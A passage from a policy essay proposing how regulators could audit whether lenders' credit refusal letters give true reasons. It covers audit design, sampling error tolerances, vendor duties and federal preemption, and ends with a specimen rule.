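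The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants precise definitions and duties limited to high-risk uses. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, argued on its behalf that broad definitions in several of the ten bills before the New York City Council could cover routine business software.

But a rule limited to AI would miss many of the faulty letters. At the first invented lender, the letters most likely to be wrong went to the 1,180 people refused by a knockout rule or an employee. A rule that depends on how much the software influenced the decision would repeat New York's mistake, because the lender has most of the evidence of that influence and could avoid the rule by adding a token human review.

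Covering every refusal that requires a notice avoids both problems. It also largely meets the Chamber's demand for precision, since lenders already have to know when they owe someone a notice.

### Who audits

A company that audits itself knows its own systems and can check every letter cheaply. Massachusetts took this approach with Earnest. But the company has an interest in finding few errors, and the regulator may never repeat the checks.

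Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor, but an auditor whom the company chooses and pays may worry about losing the client. The same conflict of interest existed in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

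Regulators have the legal powers and no client to please, but they may lack staff or skill. The Comptroller's findings in New York show that a public agency can miss most of the violations in the cases it reviews.

The best arrangement is probably for the lender to run a program on every letter, and for the regulator to draw a sample and assign an outside auditor to check it. The lender pays a fixed fee into a common fund, so the auditor earns the same whatever she finds.

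### How often

An annual audit is easy to plan and enforce, but a fault can go undetected for months between audits. If a lender installs faulty letter software in February and the auditor arrives in December, applicants will have received wrong reasons for ten months.

Requiring a full audit after every change would be too strict. A lender that updates its model monthly would need 12 samples a year, or 3,600 letters at 300 per sample. It would also have a reason to delay useful corrections.

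A rule could instead require an automatic test before each change takes effect. The lender would run last quarter's applications through the new version and check that each reason given matches the part of the system that caused the refusal. A new model, cut-off, knockout rule, letter template or vendor should trigger the test. A new cut-off is included because it moves the just-passing baseline, which may change people's reasons. The human audit could then stay annual, with extra letters from any version introduced since the last audit.

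### How many errors to tolerate

A rule that allows no errors in a sample sounds strict but fair. In practice it would fail almost everyone. Suppose the regulator is willing to accept a fault rate of 1% and the auditor reads 300 letters:

| True share of faulty letters | Chance of failing if the rule allows no faults | Chance of failing if the rule allows six |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 78% | 0.1% |
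| 1% | 95% | 3% |
| 2% | 99.8% | 39% |
| 4% | over 99.9% | 96% |

If the rule allows no faults, a lender with half the accepted error rate fails about four times in five. If it allows up to six, a lender with twice the accepted rate usually passes. Only a larger sample reduces both problems at once, so the auditor could read another 300 letters whenever she finds one to six faults.

The tolerance should cover only scattered mistakes. Once an auditor has found a software fault, the lender can search for every letter it affected, so there is no reason to leave any uncorrected. State insurance examiners' 10% benchmark would be far too loose for such faults. The tolerance should also apply separately to refusals made by score, by knockout rule and by staff, or a low error rate in the largest group could hide faults in a smaller one.

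The regulator also has to define what counts as a fault before a company can fail an audit. Tomkowitz rightly objects to laws that require companies to meet standards the government hasn't yet written. Tests of faithfulness can give contradictory results, so the rule should name the test and the acceptable baselines.

### What to publish

New York relies on employers to post their own audits, but few applicants benefit. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, about its study with Cornell University and the research institute Data & Society, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the audits.

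At the other extreme, the confidentiality of bank examinations encourages lenders to be frank, but researchers can't tell whether the examinations work.

A regulator could publish one table covering every lender, with the number of refusals, the number of letters the auditor checked and the number of faults of each kind. These figures would reveal almost nothing about how a model works. A lender that submitted nothing would appear in the table with a blank beside its name, so readers would no longer mistake a failure to report for compliance. Lenders could have a month to dispute the figures before publication.

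The regulator should publish an uncertainty range with each lender's fault rate. A lender with 3 faults in 300 letters may be no better than one with 6 in 300, but a ranking by rate would place it higher.

### What follows a failure

Penalties deter companies, but they don't help people who have already received a false reason. The man who scored 640 needs a letter telling him that nobody could confirm his income, and a chance to send his payslips. A rule should therefore first require companies to send corrected letters and offer to reconsider the applications.

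Lenders may object that such letters will attract lawsuits. Reducing the penalties for faults that lenders find and correct themselves would give them a reason to look for faults. The reduction shouldn't apply when a lender keeps making the same error.

A regulator could also suspend a model until its reasons are accurate. Better Markets (2026) similarly argues, in a submission to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, that a lender shouldn't use a model that can't give specific and accurate reasons. Suspension makes sense if nobody can work out why the model refuses people. But if the fault is in the letter software, the lender could correct the letters within days, and suspending the model would hurt applicants it would have approved.

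Better Markets also wants each lender to name a person accountable for the system. Without one, the lending staff, the modelers and the vendor can each blame the others for a wrong letter.

### Small lenders and vendors

The sample an auditor needs hardly depends on the lender's size, so small lenders pay more per applicant. Suppose an auditor takes 20 minutes per letter and charges $100 an hour. The first invented lender refuses about 18,760 people a year. Checking 300 letters from each of the three groups would cost $30,000, or about $1.60 per refusal. A small lender with 200 refusals would pay about $6,700, or $33 per refusal, for the auditor to check every letter.

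Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants AI supervision to reflect a bank's size and risk, according to ICBA's *Fed’s Bowman says AI regulations should be tailored to bank size, risk* (2026). A regulator could exempt the smallest lenders, but their applicants would lose the protection. It could instead accept a less precise audit. An auditor would need to read only 51 of the 200 letters, at a cost of $1,700, to have a 95% chance of catching at least one fault if 5% of the letters are wrong.

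Many small lenders use the same vendors, so an auditor could also test a vendor's scoring and letter software once and share the results with all the vendor's customers. Each lender would still need a check of its own knockout rules and staff decisions.

Better Markets argues that the lender should remain responsible when it outsources a decision, because applicants deal with the lender and can't choose its vendor. That is sensible, but it only works if the vendor cooperates, so the rule should bar lenders from using a vendor that won't keep old versions of its system, replay applications or answer an auditor's queries. A credit union has little power to demand such terms from a large vendor, but if every lender has to demand them, a vendor that refuses will lose the whole market. Existing contracts could have until their next renewal to comply.

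Vendors may fear that an auditor will learn enough from her queries to copy the model. The rule can forbid the auditor from keeping the answers, sharing them or working for a competitor. A vendor that claims trade secrecy could ask for limits on publication, but not on the auditor's access.

### Federal limits on state rules

States are the most likely to adopt such a rule while federal regulators are doing less, but the federal government is trying to limit state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. In March, PYMNTS's *Proposed National AI Framework Would Test Banks’ AI Decision Models* (2026) described the federal government as moving towards a national framework to unify fragmented rules. Overriding a state statute takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, so an executive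 order can't do it alone.

Companies have an interest in uniform rules. Tomkowitz says most small businesses in New York worry about complying with a patchwork of state laws on AI and privacy. A lender operating in 30 states could face 30 definitions of a faulty letter. Better Markets favors federal rules that set a minimum and let states go further. This would protect applicants better but leave some differences between states, which states could reduce by copying one another's tests and accepting one another's audits.

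A rule that refusal letters must be true is also less likely to be preempted by federal law than a rule about AI. It would apply equally to a scorecard from 1995 and to an employee using a drop-down menu, so a federal law that blocked state regulation of AI might not cover it, depending on the wording. ECOA already lets states give applicants more protection against credit discrimination than federal law does.

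National banks are harder for a state to audit. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a state attorney general may sue a national bank to enforce state law but may not inspect its records as a supervisor would. So a state could audit the invented lender, which isn't a bank, but probably couldn't send an auditor into a national bank. Insurers are easier, because Congress has left most insurance regulation to the states since 1945.

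### Other approaches

Some people who worry about automated lending would not choose a consistency audit. The closest proposal comes from Better Markets, which in November 2026 called for independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, according to NJTODAY.NEWS. In its August submission, the group asked that lenders prove a model can produce accurate reasons before using it, and keep enough records to reconstruct any decision.

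Better Markets slightly overstates the evidence when it writes that the CFPB found AI models producing refusals that lenders couldn't explain as the law requires. The bureau found that lenders hadn't validated their reasons, which doesn't prove the reasons were wrong. Better Markets' case would be much stronger if independent auditors found many letters giving false reasons at lenders whose own tests had found few.

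Bowman would rely more on banks' own risk management. In May she called for adaptable guidance and said banks were using their existing frameworks (ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman*, 2026). By July she was arguing that supervision shouldn't hinder banks' use of AI, because the technology can widen access to credit (PYMNTS's *Fed’s Bowman Says Tailored AI Supervision Drives Financial Inclusion*). A detailed rule can become outdated quickly, and it would make a bank that already validates its letters pay for the same work twice.

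The case for relying on existing risk management is weakest for the newest systems. The model risk guidance of April 2026 excludes generative AI and AI agents, as Better Markets points out. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* acknowledges that the old framework didn't fit language models but warns against removing it without a replacement. A regulator could test whether existing risk management works by comparing banks' own error rates with those in a blind sample. If the rates matched and were low, a mandatory audit would add little.

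Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that companies making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand directly, rather than explain opaque models after the fact. An explanation that matched an opaque model everywhere would be as complex as the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also argued that interpretable models are often as accurate as opaque ones on well-structured data, which would include most credit files.

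FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) argues the opposite, that machine learning can reduce both mistaken refusals and loans to people who can't repay. A regulator can settle this by having lenders build the best interpretable model they can and compare it with the complex one on the same new applicants. If the interpretable model predicts default about as well, there is little reason to allow the complex one. Even then, someone would have to check the letters, because the first invented lender already uses a simple scorecard and its software still takes reasons from the model when an employee made the decision.

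Others would compare outcomes across groups, which Better Markets argues is often the only way to detect discrimination through proxies. It cites an independent monitor's finding that gaps in Upstart's approval rates for Black applicants were "statistically and practically significant". Even ordinary factors can be proxies. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning about rent and employment records, and the letter to the woman who scored 571 gave length of employment as its reason.

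According to Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard*, disparate impact dropped out of federal ECOA enforcement on July 21, 2026, which narrowed the legal basis for such tests. Regulators should put their effort into outcomes if consistency audits found almost no false letters, large gaps in approvals remained, and other models could narrow those gaps without predicting less accurately. Both kinds of audit could use the same records.

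Applicants can also find errors that no auditor would. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) calls the ability to challenge rejections crucial, because models that use alternative data to assess people with short credit histories may make mistakes. Applicants are best able to challenge a decision when the rejection letter accurately explains it.

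### A specimen rule

The rule below is an illustration, written for the first invented lender. The numbers in it are examples.

| Clause | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| **1. Scope.** This rule covers every refusal for which the law requires reasons, whether a model, a knockout rule or an employee caused it. The lender must also report how many people started an application. | The lender adds a token human review to escape the rule, or turns people away before they formally apply. |
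| **2. Records.** For each application, the lender must keep the inputs, model version, score, cut-off, knockout rules triggered, override and its grounds, decision and letter for four years. It must send the regulator a cryptographic commitment to these records daily. | The auditor can't reconstruct a decision, or the lender rewrites the file. |
| **3. Method.** Before each quarter, the lender must file its baseline, its grouping of inputs and the meaning of each phrase in its letters. | The lender chooses the most presentable reason after seeing the application. |
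| **4. Automatic check.** A program must compare every letter with the part of the system that caused the refusal. The lender must test any new model, cut-off, knockout rule or letter software on last quarter's applications before using it. | Software sends the same wrong reason to hundreds of people, like the man who scored 640. |
| **5. Annual audit.** The regulator must assign the auditor, pay her from a common fund and draw 300 letters each from refusals by score, by knockout rule and by staff. | The lender hires a lenient auditor, or a large group of sound letters hides a small group of faulty ones. |
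| **6. Vendors.** The lender may not use a vendor that refuses to replay applications or answer the auditor's queries. | Nobody can check the score or the reasons because the vendor won't cooperate. |
| **7. Result.** Seven or more faults in any group of 300 is a failure. After one to six, the auditor must read another 300 letters from that group, or all that remain, and the lender fails if more than 12 of the 600 are faulty. The lender must correct every instance of a repeated software fault, whatever the count. | A careful lender fails because of one slip, or a lender treats a repeated fault as an acceptable error rate. |
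| **8. Correction.** Within 30 days of confirming a fault, the lender must send each affected applicant the true reason and offer to reconsider the application. | An applicant spends a year fixing the wrong problem. |
| **9. Publication.** The regulator must publish the results for every lender each year, including those that submitted nothing. | A lender hides a bad result by staying silent, as employers could in New York. |
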